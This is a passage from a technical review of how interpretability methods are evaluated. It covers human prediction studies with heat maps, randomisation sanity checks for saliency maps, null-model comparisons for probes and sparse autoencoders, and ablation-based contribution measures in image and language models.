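This first experiment had only ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks. A second, with 10 experts and 13 lay people, found no significant difference between the two groups. Participants answered correctly 91% of the time with natural examples and 72% with synthetic ones. The second experiment also tested smaller displays. With one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, accuracy was 73% for a natural photograph and about 65% for a synthetic image. Many publications show just one synthetic image for a channel, and with that display people in this experiment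 scored only about 15 percentage points above chance.

These results are good evidence that examples tell people something about what a channel responds to. Picking channels by hand for their clear patterns explains little of people's success, because accuracy was only slightly lower for channels picked at random.

But the researchers made the task as easy as they could, to find the best performance people could reach. They ranked 50,000 photographs by each channel's average activation. The strongly activating choice was always among the top 110 and the other was among the bottom 20. A person could do very well at this without being able to rank two photographs that activate the channel moderately. Borowski and colleagues say the results may not hold for less extreme photographs, and the changes in unit names at lower thresholds are another reason to doubt that they would.

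The weakly activating examples also gave participants information that an ordinary activation map lacks. The experiment used activations from before ReLU, where the lowest values are negative. After ReLU, a photograph that strongly suppresses a channel and one that has no effect on it can both produce a blank map. Several participants relied on the weakly activating examples. Some said that once they recognised which new photograph resembled these examples, they could choose the other without working out what excited the channel.

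A correct prediction also doesn't show that the channel has a special role in the network. People might predict the response of a random mixture of channels quite well too. The experiment didn't include such mixtures, but annotators who read BERT's top-activating sentences had found patterns for random directions as readily as for neurons. The task doesn't test whether people can predict the classifier's label either.

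### Choosing the model's answer from heat maps

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could tell from heat maps what a model had predicted and whether the prediction was right. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each. The heat maps came from Grad-CAM and from BagNet, an image classifier that computes a heat map for each class as part of making its prediction.

Participants saw four heat maps of one photograph of a bird, each for a different species. The researchers left out the species' names to stop people from relying on what they knew about birds. Participants chose the species they thought was correct and the species they thought the model had predicted. Guessing would be right 25% of the time on either question.

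| Question | Grad-CAM, model right | Grad-CAM, model wrong | BagNet, model right | BagNet, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which species is correct? | 71% | 26% | 46% | 32% |
| Which did the model predict? | 69% | 54% | 50% | 30% |

When the model was right, the two questions had the same answer. When it was wrong, people using Grad-CAM maps identified its prediction more than half the time but found the correct species about as often as they would by guessing, so the maps gave them almost no information about the right answer. Everyday objects were harder than birds. With Grad-CAM maps of ImageNet photographs, people identified the model's prediction in 48% of cases when it was right and 36% when it was wrong.

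The BagNet results are more surprising because participants struggled to predict the model's output even from faithful maps. BagNet adds up the values in each class's map and predicts the class with the highest total, so participants only had to find the map with the most red overall. They chose correctly only 50% of the time when the model was right and 30% when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that the maps for the leading classes look too similar. Totals are also hard to judge by eye. A patch of 10 cells with a value of 1 each is more noticeable than a pale area of 60 cells with a value of 0.2 each, but the patch adds up to 10 and the pale area to 12.

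In another task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated their confidence in it. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they believed 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. But no group saw the predictions without heat maps, so it's unclear how much of the belief was due to the maps, since some people may tend to agree with a computer anyway.

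### Deciding whether to accept a label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people whether an image classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence score. A control group saw nothing else, and the others also saw one of four aids: a Grad-CAM map, a map from another saliency method called Extremal Perturbation, a map from a program that highlights the most noticeable object, or the three most similar training photographs with the same label.

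The program that highlights objects is a useful comparison because its maps contain no information about the classifier. If they help people as much as saliency maps do, the benefit of saliency maps probably doesn't come from information about the model.

| Shown in addition to the label and confidence | Everyday objects (ImageNet) | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
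| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Noticeable-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday objects, people's performance didn't differ significantly among the three kinds of map, but people who saw similar photographs did significantly better than those who saw Grad-CAM or noticeable-object maps. On dog breeds, people who saw Extremal Perturbation maps or similar photographs did significantly worse than those who saw only the confidence score.

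The percentages need careful interpretation because the researchers deliberately included many errors. A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had ordinary mistakes, and a third had mistakes caused by small, deliberate changes to the image. Someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, which is better than any group did on dog breeds.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore also estimated accuracy on unaltered photographs with the usual mix of easy and hard cases. For everyday objects, a rule that accepted labels above a fixed confidence score was right 80.8% of the time. People with only the label and confidence score reached 84.8%, and those who also had a map reached up to 88.8%. Much of the apparent benefit of maps may have nothing to do with the classifier, because people with noticeable-object maps also beat the fixed rule by at least about six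 points. They rejected labels more often, which helped them catch mistakes.

For dog breeds, people shown any of the maps did worse than the fixed rule, probably because they didn't know the breeds well enough to correct the classifier. A Grad-CAM map that highlights a beagle's head does little to help someone who can't tell a beagle from a foxhound. On the deliberately altered dog photographs, heat maps and similar photographs tended to make people agree with wrong labels.

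Experience with the methods may not solve this. Among 11 machine-learning researchers, the five who used Grad-CAM were right 68% of the time, and the six who used similar photographs were right 77% of the time. The groups are so small that this comparison is only tentative.

Both teams also checked whether maps that fit the object better led to better decisions. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between the fit and people's confidence in a prediction. Nguyen and colleagues found correlations of only 0.15 to 0.22 between their three measures of fit and people's accuracy for Grad-CAM on everyday objects. The correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dog breeds and for Extremal Perturbation on both kinds of photograph. A display that scores well in Zhao and colleagues' alignment task may therefore do little to help people spot a classifier's mistakes.

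### Does a more faithful map help?

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested saliency methods on 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios and found that the methods' usefulness varied widely from one scenario to another. Such comparisons can't isolate the effect of faithfulness, because the maps also differ in sharpness, complexity and area.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how faithful heat maps were. They simulated an AI that sorted line graphs into class A or class B by a pattern in one stretch of the line. Because they had designed the rule, they knew which stretch a correct heat map should highlight. They assigned 200 people to four groups, whose heat maps overlapped the true stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each person practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer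 for 20 more without feedback. The graphs were artificial, so people couldn't rely on prior knowledge, as they might with pictures of dogs or birds.

Participants made less accurate predictions when the maps were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct, but did no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so small improvements in a faithfulness score may or may not help readers. Lower correctness mainly reduced the number of participants who worked out how to predict the answers. Even with perfectly correct maps, only some participants did much better than chance.

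Some participants who predicted well still described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what the AI had used. This can happen when two rules give the same answer on most test cases. If nearly every beagle in a test set has floppy ears and a white muzzle, a person who thinks the classifier relies on ears will predict its labels well even if it relies on muzzles. Accurate prediction is better evidence of understanding than an impression of the map, but it doesn't prove that a person has found the right rule.

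Many evaluations still measure people's impressions. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience saw gradient maps from three versions of a model and rated how much they agreed that a map gave enough information to understand the decision and that it made them trust the classification. Such ratings can show which maps people prefer. But in Baer and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings were related to their own accuracy only when the maps were fully correct, and someone rating a map from a real model usually can't know whether the map is fully correct. Participants in *HIVE* also lowered their ratings of their own understanding after learning how well they had done.

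A harder test would ask people to predict the output for an altered input, after seeing the original input, its output and the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) calls this counterfactual simulation and distinguishes it from forward simulation, in which people predict an output from an input and its explanation. For the beagle photograph, people might be asked whether the label would change if something covered the dog's ear. This question comes closer to testing a caption's claim that the model uses the ear.

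Language models can answer such questions in place of people, but they can bypass the explanation, as the paper's title warns. A language model that recognises a beagle could predict the label "beagle" without using the heat map, so a correct answer wouldn't show whether the map helped. A control group that gets no map would help to detect this in both language models and people. Human studies also needn't be very expensive. Kim and colleagues paid $70 for one of their Grad-CAM studies with 50 participants, although designing a good task took far more time and effort.

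## Comparing the map with one from an untrained model

When a saliency map outlines a beagle's head, the outline may come entirely from the photograph rather than from anything the classifier has learned. To check, a researcher can compute the same kind of map for the same photograph with an untrained network. If the two maps look alike, the first isn't evidence of anything the classifier learned in training.

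Adebayo and colleagues built two tests on this idea. One of them destroys what the network has learned:

1. Compute the saliency map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Do the same for the next layer down, and continue until every weight is random.
4. After each step, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

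For Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps. The team also randomised one layer at a time while leaving the others trained.

In the other test, the team shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 0 might have the label 7, and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. A network can only do this by memorising the pictures, and on new pictures it does no better than guessing. Its maps should therefore look different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

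They measured similarity in four ways. Two are rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixels by value, one using signed values and the other absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness and pattern in small patches, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. Identical maps score 1 on all four measures, and unrelated maps should score about 0. When they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, all four averages were within 0.002 of zero.

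### Which methods passed

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed under both tests, so Adebayo and colleagues count them as passing. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. In one example, the team computed guided backpropagation maps for a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, before and after randomising its weights. The two maps are almost impossible to tell apart, so a doctor couldn't use the first one to find out how the trained network estimates age.

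Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back to the image. Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Nie and colleagues that suggests this procedure partly reconstructs the input. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, so its fine detail comes from guided backpropagation, which barely responds to the model's weights.

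Grad-CAM passed, but its SSIM scores on Inception v3 stayed close to those of the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM maps are smooth and often have large areas at zero, which may keep SSIM high even if the brightest region moves.

### Why integrated gradients got a split result

For integrated gradients, and for the gradient multiplied by the input, the result depended on the measure. After the team had randomised several blocks of layers, the shape of a junco, a small bird, was still visible in the maps, and the rank correlation of the absolute values was still high. But the rank correlation of the signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

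Multiplying the gradients by the input can produce this pattern. Suppose four pixels have values 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, and the baseline is black. Suppose also that their average gradients are 1, −1, 1 and −1 in the trained network, and 1, 1, −1 and −1 in the random one. The trained map is then 0.8, −0.8, 0.2 and −0.2, and the random map is 0.8, 0.8, −0.2 and −0.2. The absolute values are identical, so their correlation is 1, but the rank correlation of the signed values is 0. Randomising the weights changed which pixels count for or against the label, but the brighter pixels still get the larger absolute values.

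Sundararajan and Taly replied in a 2018 note that integrated gradients passes when the test uses signed values, according to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't help someone looking at a map of absolute values.

### How an untrained network finds edges

Adebayo and colleagues also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network or training data. This output closely resembled some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. A reader could easily mistake the highlighted edges for the reasons behind a label.

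An untrained convolutional network can also pick out edges. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a network that applies one small filter to an image, passes the results through ReLU and adds them up. Suppose a row of pixels has the value 0.2 up to some point and 1 after it, and the filter has the random weights 0.5, −1 and 0.7. The filter's output is 0.04 in the dark stretch and 0.2 in the bright stretch. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The output is negative only where the filter is centred on the first bright pixel (0.1 − 1 + 0.7 = −0.2), and ReLU sets it to zero there.

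A pixel's gradient is the sum of the weights that connect it to the positive outputs. Away from the edge, the sum includes all three weights, and the gradient is 0.2. The last dark pixel and the first two bright ones are each missing a different weight, so their gradients are −0.3, 1.2 and −0.5. The edge therefore shows up in the map even though the filter's weights are random. The same thing may happen in networks with many layers, but the derivation covers only one layer.

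### Does the result depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images can determine whether a saliency method passes this test. Images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, contain nothing except the digit, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may do so too. The similarity between the two maps is then no evidence against the saliency method. Many ImageNet photographs have a single object in the centre, which could cause the same problem.

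The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use for the test.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should attend to only part of the picture:

- For half of the MNIST images, they deleted the bottom half of the digit. The network had to report whether the picture was complete.
- They added a rectangle, the outline of a circle or nothing to each digit. One network had to identify the digit and another the addition, and both were 99% accurate.
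- They put two small ImageNet photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon. The correct label was always that of the photograph from one fixed group of five classes, in this case the espresso. The network was about 77% accurate.

In the example maps for the paired photographs, plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted both halves for the random network but only the espresso for the trained network. Both methods therefore pass this comparison on these tasks.

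The evidence consists of example maps from simple tasks, compared by eye, but it is enough to show that guided backpropagation maps sometimes depend on the weights. Someone with an ordinary photograph of a single beagle still can't rely on the method, because a random network might produce the same map. Selvaraju and colleagues also got nearly identical guided backpropagation maps for a cat and a dog in the same photograph. That finding may be compatible with the result for paired photographs, since the network there never needed to use the baboon, whereas an ordinary classifier has to recognise both the cat and the dog.

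In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) interprets a failed test as applying to a particular combination of method and task. In her view, it shows that a network's architecture alone can produce something that looks like an explanation, but not that the method is insensitive to weights in general.

The result also depends on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a smoothed version of each on three networks that locate objects in photographs. They inspected maps for 15 photographs and gave each pairing of method and network up to 7 points for how much the maps changed when the weights were random. All four methods got 7 points on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD512. On Faster R-CNN, both versions of integrated gradients got 5 and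 both versions of guided backpropagation got 1.

They conclude that the detector affects the outcome more than the saliency method does. This is less surprising given their observation that EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs. Without ReLUs, guided backpropagation never sets negative values to zero, so it is the same as the plain gradient. Guided backpropagation's high score on that detector is therefore the plain gradient's score. The smaller differences between scores don't mean much, because the test used 15 photographs and points were awarded by eye.

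### Why noise gets a good score

The test rewards maps for changing, and random noise changes completely every time. Binder and colleagues show how this affects SSIM. One of the two factors in its formula is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps in a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance (how far they rise and fall together) and $C$ is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and $C$ is 0.01. If a method's maps before and after randomisation have a covariance of 0.6, the factor is 0.60. If the method paints random dots, the covariance is about zero and the factor is 0.005. The random dots win, although they contain no information about the network.

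Gradients in deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, so some of the plain gradient's good score may have nothing to do with faithfulness. SSIM can also make a method look worse than it is by overstating how similar two maps are. On Faster R-CNN, random weights produced maps with a checkerboard pattern, and Padmanabhan and colleagues report that the pattern raised SSIM even though it had shifted across the image.

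Randomising from the top down also leaves the lower layers trained until late in the procedure. These layers determine which regions of the photograph produce strong activations, and Binder and colleagues prove that strong activations tend to remain dominant when the weights are random. By their formula, if ten activations are at least ten times as large as ten others, the small ones together have at most about a 3% chance of contributing more than the large ones to a neuron above them. With 1,000 small activations, the bound rises to 25%. A lake that barely activates the lower layers will therefore usually stay dark in a faithful map, even when the upper layers are randomised.

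In some networks, randomising a layer hardly changes the output. ResNets, for example, have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were clearly correlated. A faithful map should then stay similar too, but under this test, that similarity would count against it.

These problems may explain why two kinds of evaluation give conflicting results. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients and integrated gradients in the randomisation test. It did better than both when Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each method rated highest and measured how much the prediction worsened. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes shares of the output score back through the network, showed the same pattern. Blurring is an imperfect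 standard because it produces images unlike those the network learned from, and other ways of altering a region give different results. But it tests the trained network rather than a randomised one that nobody would use.

Binder and colleagues accept that a map should change when a change to the weights alters the model's behaviour. They recommend using the test only to detect whether randomisation affects a method's maps, not to rank the methods that pass. Comparing maps from two networks trained separately on the same images would also help. If those maps are no more alike than maps from a trained and a random network, a low similarity score in the test is weak evidence that a method's maps depend on what the network learned.

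### A dead salmon and a random BERT

Comparisons with an untrained network are just as important for pictures of internal activity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 brain-imaging study in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Brain-imaging software tests the signal separately in each voxel, a small block of tissue, and colours the voxels with a significant result. Using standard methods of the time, the researchers found voxels in the dead fish that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs.

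The researchers had not corrected for the number of tests. Chance alone would produce a result with p < 0.05 less than 5% of the time. If software runs 1,000 such tests on pure noise, about 50 will be significant, and a picture that colours only those 50 appears to show a real effect.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows a similar picture for a BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged each layer's activations over the tokens in each sentence. They computed the principal components of each layer, the directions in which its activations vary most. Their grid has a cell for each component in each layer, coloured if the component's correlation with the sentiment of the reviews has p < 0.05. This BERT has never learned anything, yet a reader could take the coloured cells for the places where it represents sentiment.

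With 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.11 is enough to colour a cell, so the component and the sentiment may share little more than 1% of their variance. At the 5% significance level, chance alone would colour about ten cells in a grid of 200. The Bonferroni correction divides that level by the number of tests, which gives 0.00025 for 200 cells and raises the required correlation to about 0.21. The paper deliberately omits such a correction and predicts that one would remove the coloured cells.

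A correction can't remove every false impression of this kind. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a network's activations, on the same random BERT. It predicted the sentiment of reviews better than chance. This effect is real, because random weights scramble the words but don't erase them. If "awful" tends to produce similar activations wherever it appears, a probe can learn to associate them with bad reviews. It would be wrong to conclude from the probe's accuracy that BERT had learned to recognise sentiment.

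### Testing a result against many random networks

The paper's remedy for this is to compare a result with what the same method finds in random networks. The researcher chooses a score $T$, such as the accuracy of a probe, computes it for the trained network, and then repeats the whole analysis on $B$ networks with random weights. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T \ge T_{\text{obs}}}{B + 1}$$

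where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the trained network's score. Suppose a probe is 71% accurate on the trained network, and three of 20 random networks reach at least 71%. Then $\hat{p}$ is 4/21, or 0.19, and the result isn't significant. If none of them does, $\hat{p}$ is 1/21, or 0.048, the lowest value possible with 20 networks. With 100 networks, the minimum is 0.0099.

The problem of multiple tests arises again when testing a whole grid of cells. A researcher would need 3,999 random networks to reach the Bonferroni limit for 200 cells. They can use far fewer by recording only the highest score in each random network's grid and comparing the trained network's cells with these maxima. Twenty random networks are enough for a test at the 5% level, although more would improve the chance of detecting a real effect.

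The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each:

| Task | Data and model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 1,000 sentences, BERT | All layers clearly better | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech | 500 sentences, BERT | Large advantage | Only middle layers significantly better, by much less |
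| Latitude and longitude of named places | Place names, Pythia-160M | R² of about 0.45 from the embeddings alone | Final layers better by about 25 standard deviations |

BERT may have learned something about sentiment that this test missed. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and 1,000 sentences are few for a probe with 768 inputs. The result also shows that better-than-chance accuracy is a poor standard, since random networks reach it too.

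The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack part-of-speech information. The word "the" is always an article, for example, so a probe that can recognise the word can also identify its part of speech. Each token's embedding already contains much of this information when it enters the model, and random layers preserve it, so the comparison with random networks measures only what the trained layers add.

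The experiment on places separates these contributions most clearly, because the random networks kept the trained embeddings. The probe predicted about 45% of the variation in the coordinates (measured by R²) before any layer had processed the names, and about 38% after the last random layer. It predicted the coordinates better from the trained layers than from the random ones. A difference of 25 standard deviations is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it can still be small, and the paper describes the improvement as slight.

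### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the comparison on sparse autoencoder features. They used Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights and trained autoencoders on five versions of each:

- the trained model
- the model with all weights redrawn at random, with the same mean and variance in each weight matrix as after training
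- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- the model at the very start of its training
- a control, in which a token gets a new random embedding every time it occurs.

A language model described 100 randomly chosen features per autoencoder, using examples that activated each feature. It then used each description to judge whether the feature was active on marked tokens in other excerpts. For the largest model studied, the scores for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. For the smallest models, the random versions scored relatively poorly. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, in which the scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

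The control suggests why random models do so well. Even with random weights, the token "Paris" has the same embedding wherever it occurs, so an autoencoder can learn a feature that is active only on "Paris". The description "the word Paris" then predicts the feature almost perfectly. In the control, "Paris" has no fixed embedding, so the autoencoder has no such feature to learn.

To tell such features from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. A feature active on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight different tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, but it tended to be lower in random models and didn't rise in the same way. The control had the highest entropy, yet its features were nearly impossible to describe, so high entropy alone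 doesn't make a feature abstract. Features with both high entropy and an accurate description are more promising.

Ten excerpts with "Paris" shaded in each could come from a model with random weights, so they don't show by themselves that a model learned anything in training. A feature that responds to "Paris", "the capital of France" and a description of the Eiffel Tower would be much harder to find in an untrained model.

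Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why random networks are so easy to describe. One is that each text contains only a few of the many possible words and topics, and multiplying the input by random weights preserves this structure. The other is that random networks create some of the structure themselves. Experiments with small artificial networks gave some support to both, but they leave open which matters more in language models.

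Their results are averages over features from one family of language models, and other kinds of data may behave differently. They don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models, and they cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from randomly initialized ones. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once, isn't visible in any single token.

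*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomises parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. Autoencoders with parts frozen at random values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones, so a good score is also weak evidence that the autoencoder has learned the right features.

### Choosing what to randomise

An untrained network is a null model because it lacks the learned mechanism the researcher hopes to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several null models and recommends that researchers report which one they used, since the choice determines what the comparison tests.

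| Null model | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Does the result require any training? |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Do the layers add anything to what the embeddings contain? |
| One layer or block random | Does the result depend on what this part has learned? |
| Network trained on shuffled labels | Does the result depend on the true relation between inputs and labels? |
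| Random rotation of a layer's activations | Are the individual units special, or would any mixture of them do? |
| Partly trained network | Had the result already appeared at this point in training? |

Most of these need no new training and very little computing. The network trained on shuffled labels must be trained, as must the partly trained network if nobody saved a copy during the original training. The random rotation is the most similar to the comparison with random directions in BERT.

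The way a researcher draws the random weights also matters. Heap and colleagues found that models with redrawn weights resembled trained models more closely than models at the start of training did. They suspect this is because weights change in size during training, and their redrawn weights kept the trained size. A researcher who used only the starting weights might attribute to training a difference that comes from the size of the weights.

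Activation maps are harder to compare than saliency maps. The trained and random classifiers can both have a "beagle" output, so a researcher can compare their saliency maps for it directly. But channel 87 of a random network has no particular relation to channel 87 of the trained one, so the researcher has to compare all the channels in each network, for instance by counting how many overlap with "ear" as well as the published channel does. Searching every random network for its best channel also accounts for the researcher having chosen the published one from hundreds.

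A map that passes such a test depends on what the network has learned, but it may still misrepresent how the network works. Suppose we flip a perfectly faithful saliency map from left to right. Randomizing the weights changes the flipped map as much as the original, so the flipped map gets the same rank correlations and passes whenever the original does. But it highlights the grass on the left when the network relied on the beagle's ear on the right. An accurate probe has a similar limitation, because it may detect information that training put into a layer but that later layers never use.

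## Testing whether bright units and regions affect the output

A unit can have a fitting name, depend on what the network learned, and activate in the right place, yet have no effect on the network's predicted label. To test for an effect, a researcher can estimate the unit's contribution to the output, or change its activation and measure how the output changes.

### Four units and one output

Suppose the last layer of a small classifier has four units. The score for "beagle" is the sum of their activations, each multiplied by an output weight.

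| Unit | Activation | Output weight | Contribution | Score if the unit is set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2 | −1.5 | −3 | 5.08 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −0.92 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0.08 |

The contributions add up to a score of 2.08 for "beagle". On a shared colour scale, unit 1 is four times as bright as any other unit, but it affects the score least. Unit 2, the second brightest, lowers the score, and removing it more than doubles the score.

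Ranking the units by their weights wouldn't work either, because unit 4 has the largest weight but unit 3 contributes more. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger individual weights matter more in image classifiers. They ranked the weights by absolute size, and again by how much accuracy changed when they set each one to zero. The top tenths of the two rankings shared at most about 25% of their weights, compared with about 10% for unrelated rankings. Some large weights were still essential. When the team removed the largest tenth and retrained the network, accuracy stayed 10–20% below its original level, and the lasting loss came from removing a narrow band around the largest 0.1%.

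The contributions in the table are exact because the score is a weighted sum. A deep network has no single output weight for each unit, so researchers use the gradient instead, which can change as the activation changes. For example, suppose the score is ReLU(*h* − 3), where *h* is a unit's activation. At *h* = 5, the score is 2 and the gradient is 1, so activation times gradient gives 5, but setting the unit to zero lowers the score by only 2. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero would give 2, though when many units interact, this method's result can also differ from the effect of removing one unit.

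### What to put in place of the activation

Setting a unit to zero measures what would happen if it were silent, but some units are never silent. If unit 3 has an average activation of 0.9 across photographs, setting it to this average changes the score by (1 − 0.9) × 3 = 0.3, instead of 3. Melander and colleagues give the same adjustment for estimates based on gradients:

$$C_j = (h_j - h'_j)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}$$

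Here $h_j$ is the unit's activation, $h'_j$ is its activation at the baseline and $y$ is the output.

Both numbers are correct. A unit that is always near 0.9 acts mostly like a constant added to the score. Zero ablation counts that constant as part of the unit's contribution, whereas average ablation counts only the effect of the unit's difference from its average on this photograph. The choice of method can also change the ranking. If the four units average 7, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, their contributions relative to the average are 0.01, −2.25, 0.3 and 1.6, so unit 4 now matters far more than unit 3.

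An average can also be unnatural. A unit with an activation of 10 on a tenth of all inputs and 0 on the rest averages 1, a value it never takes. Activation patching avoids this by using the unit's value from another input, such as a photograph of a cat. If unit 3 also has an activation of 1 for the cat, the patch changes nothing. The unit raises the score for "beagle" in both photographs, but it doesn't help explain why the photograph of the beagle scores higher. Results depend on which cat photograph the researcher picks, so it is best to repeat the test with many replacement inputs.

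A report that ablating the ear channel lowered the score by 3 is therefore incomplete unless it gives the value that replaced the channel's activations. A small effect also doesn't prove that the model wasn't using the channel, because other units may compensate when it is ablated.

### Mapping contributions across a whole network

Melander and colleagues' method, contribution decomposition (CODEC, March 2026), applies these ideas to every channel in a layer at once. For ResNet-50, it works as follows:

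1. Choose one output to explain, normally the score of the class the network ranks highest.
2. Estimate the contribution of each channel at each position, and add up the positions to get one number per channel.
3. Repeat this for 50,000 photographs.
4. Train a sparse autoencoder on the resulting table to find "modes", groups of channels that tend to contribute together.

Step 4 uses the same kind of tool that others use to find features in language models, but applies it to contributions instead of activations.

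In all the layers measured, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, increasingly so in deeper layers. A grid of channel activations therefore shows many bright cells that have little to do with the decision. Some bright cells even count against it, as unit 2 does in the example. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions at some positions tended to have large negative ones at others. This link weakened in later layers, where each channel's contributions were more consistently of one sign.

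To test whether the contributions identify channels that affect the output, the team found the mode most correlated with each class, removed the channels with the highest weights in it, and measured accuracy on that class and on another class chosen at random. Removing 2% of the channels for the "black widow" spider class greatly reduced accuracy on that class but had little effect on other classes. Across the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the team could eliminate accuracy on the target class by removing fewer channels when they used modes based on contributions rather than activations. Modes based on contributions also did better when the team instead kept only the selected channels.

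Contribution modes are computed from the winning class's score and use only positive contributions, so they contain information about the output that activations lack. This built-in advantage makes their higher correlation with classes less surprising. It doesn't undermine the ablation result, because the ablation tested which map better predicts the effect of removing a channel.

Activations failed most strikingly in the late layers of ViT-B, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes each one as a token. The activation modes became more correlated with classes in deeper layers, so their maps would have looked more convincing. But in the deeper half of the network, removing the channels they highlighted damaged other classes more than the target class. Melander and colleagues suggest that some of these channels represent a class while reducing the network's support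 for it, much as inhibitory neurons in the brain can carry information about a feature and suppress it. Contribution modes, by contrast, became better at singling out the target class in deeper layers.

These tests on ViT-B were small, with six trials per layer and ten target classes per trial. The effects were weaker than in ResNet-50, possibly because summing contributions over patches suits a transformer less well. Removing a single block's entire attention layer, or the entire layer of neurons after it, lowered performance by only about 10%, because skip connections carry most of the information past the removed layer. A map of one of these layers can therefore show many bright, class-related units that the network could largely do without.

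### Are selective units more important?

The question of whether tidy-looking units matter is older than contribution maps. Morcos and colleagues raised it in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), using a measure of how strongly a unit prefers one class:

$$\text{class selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 4 on beagles and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 3/5, or 0.6. One that responds equally to all classes has a selectivity of 0.

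They then removed units and measured how far the network's overall accuracy fell. Selective units were no more important than unselective ones. Selectivity even correlated negatively with importance, though almost all of that correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. According to a review, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), most units had little effect on accuracy, and the critical ones were just as likely to have ambiguous responses as clear ones. Researchers who display only units with clear patterns may therefore leave out many of the units the network depends on.

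*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured accuracy separately for each class. Removing a single unit tended to significantly reduce accuracy on some classes, and the unit's selectivity predicted these losses reasonably well.

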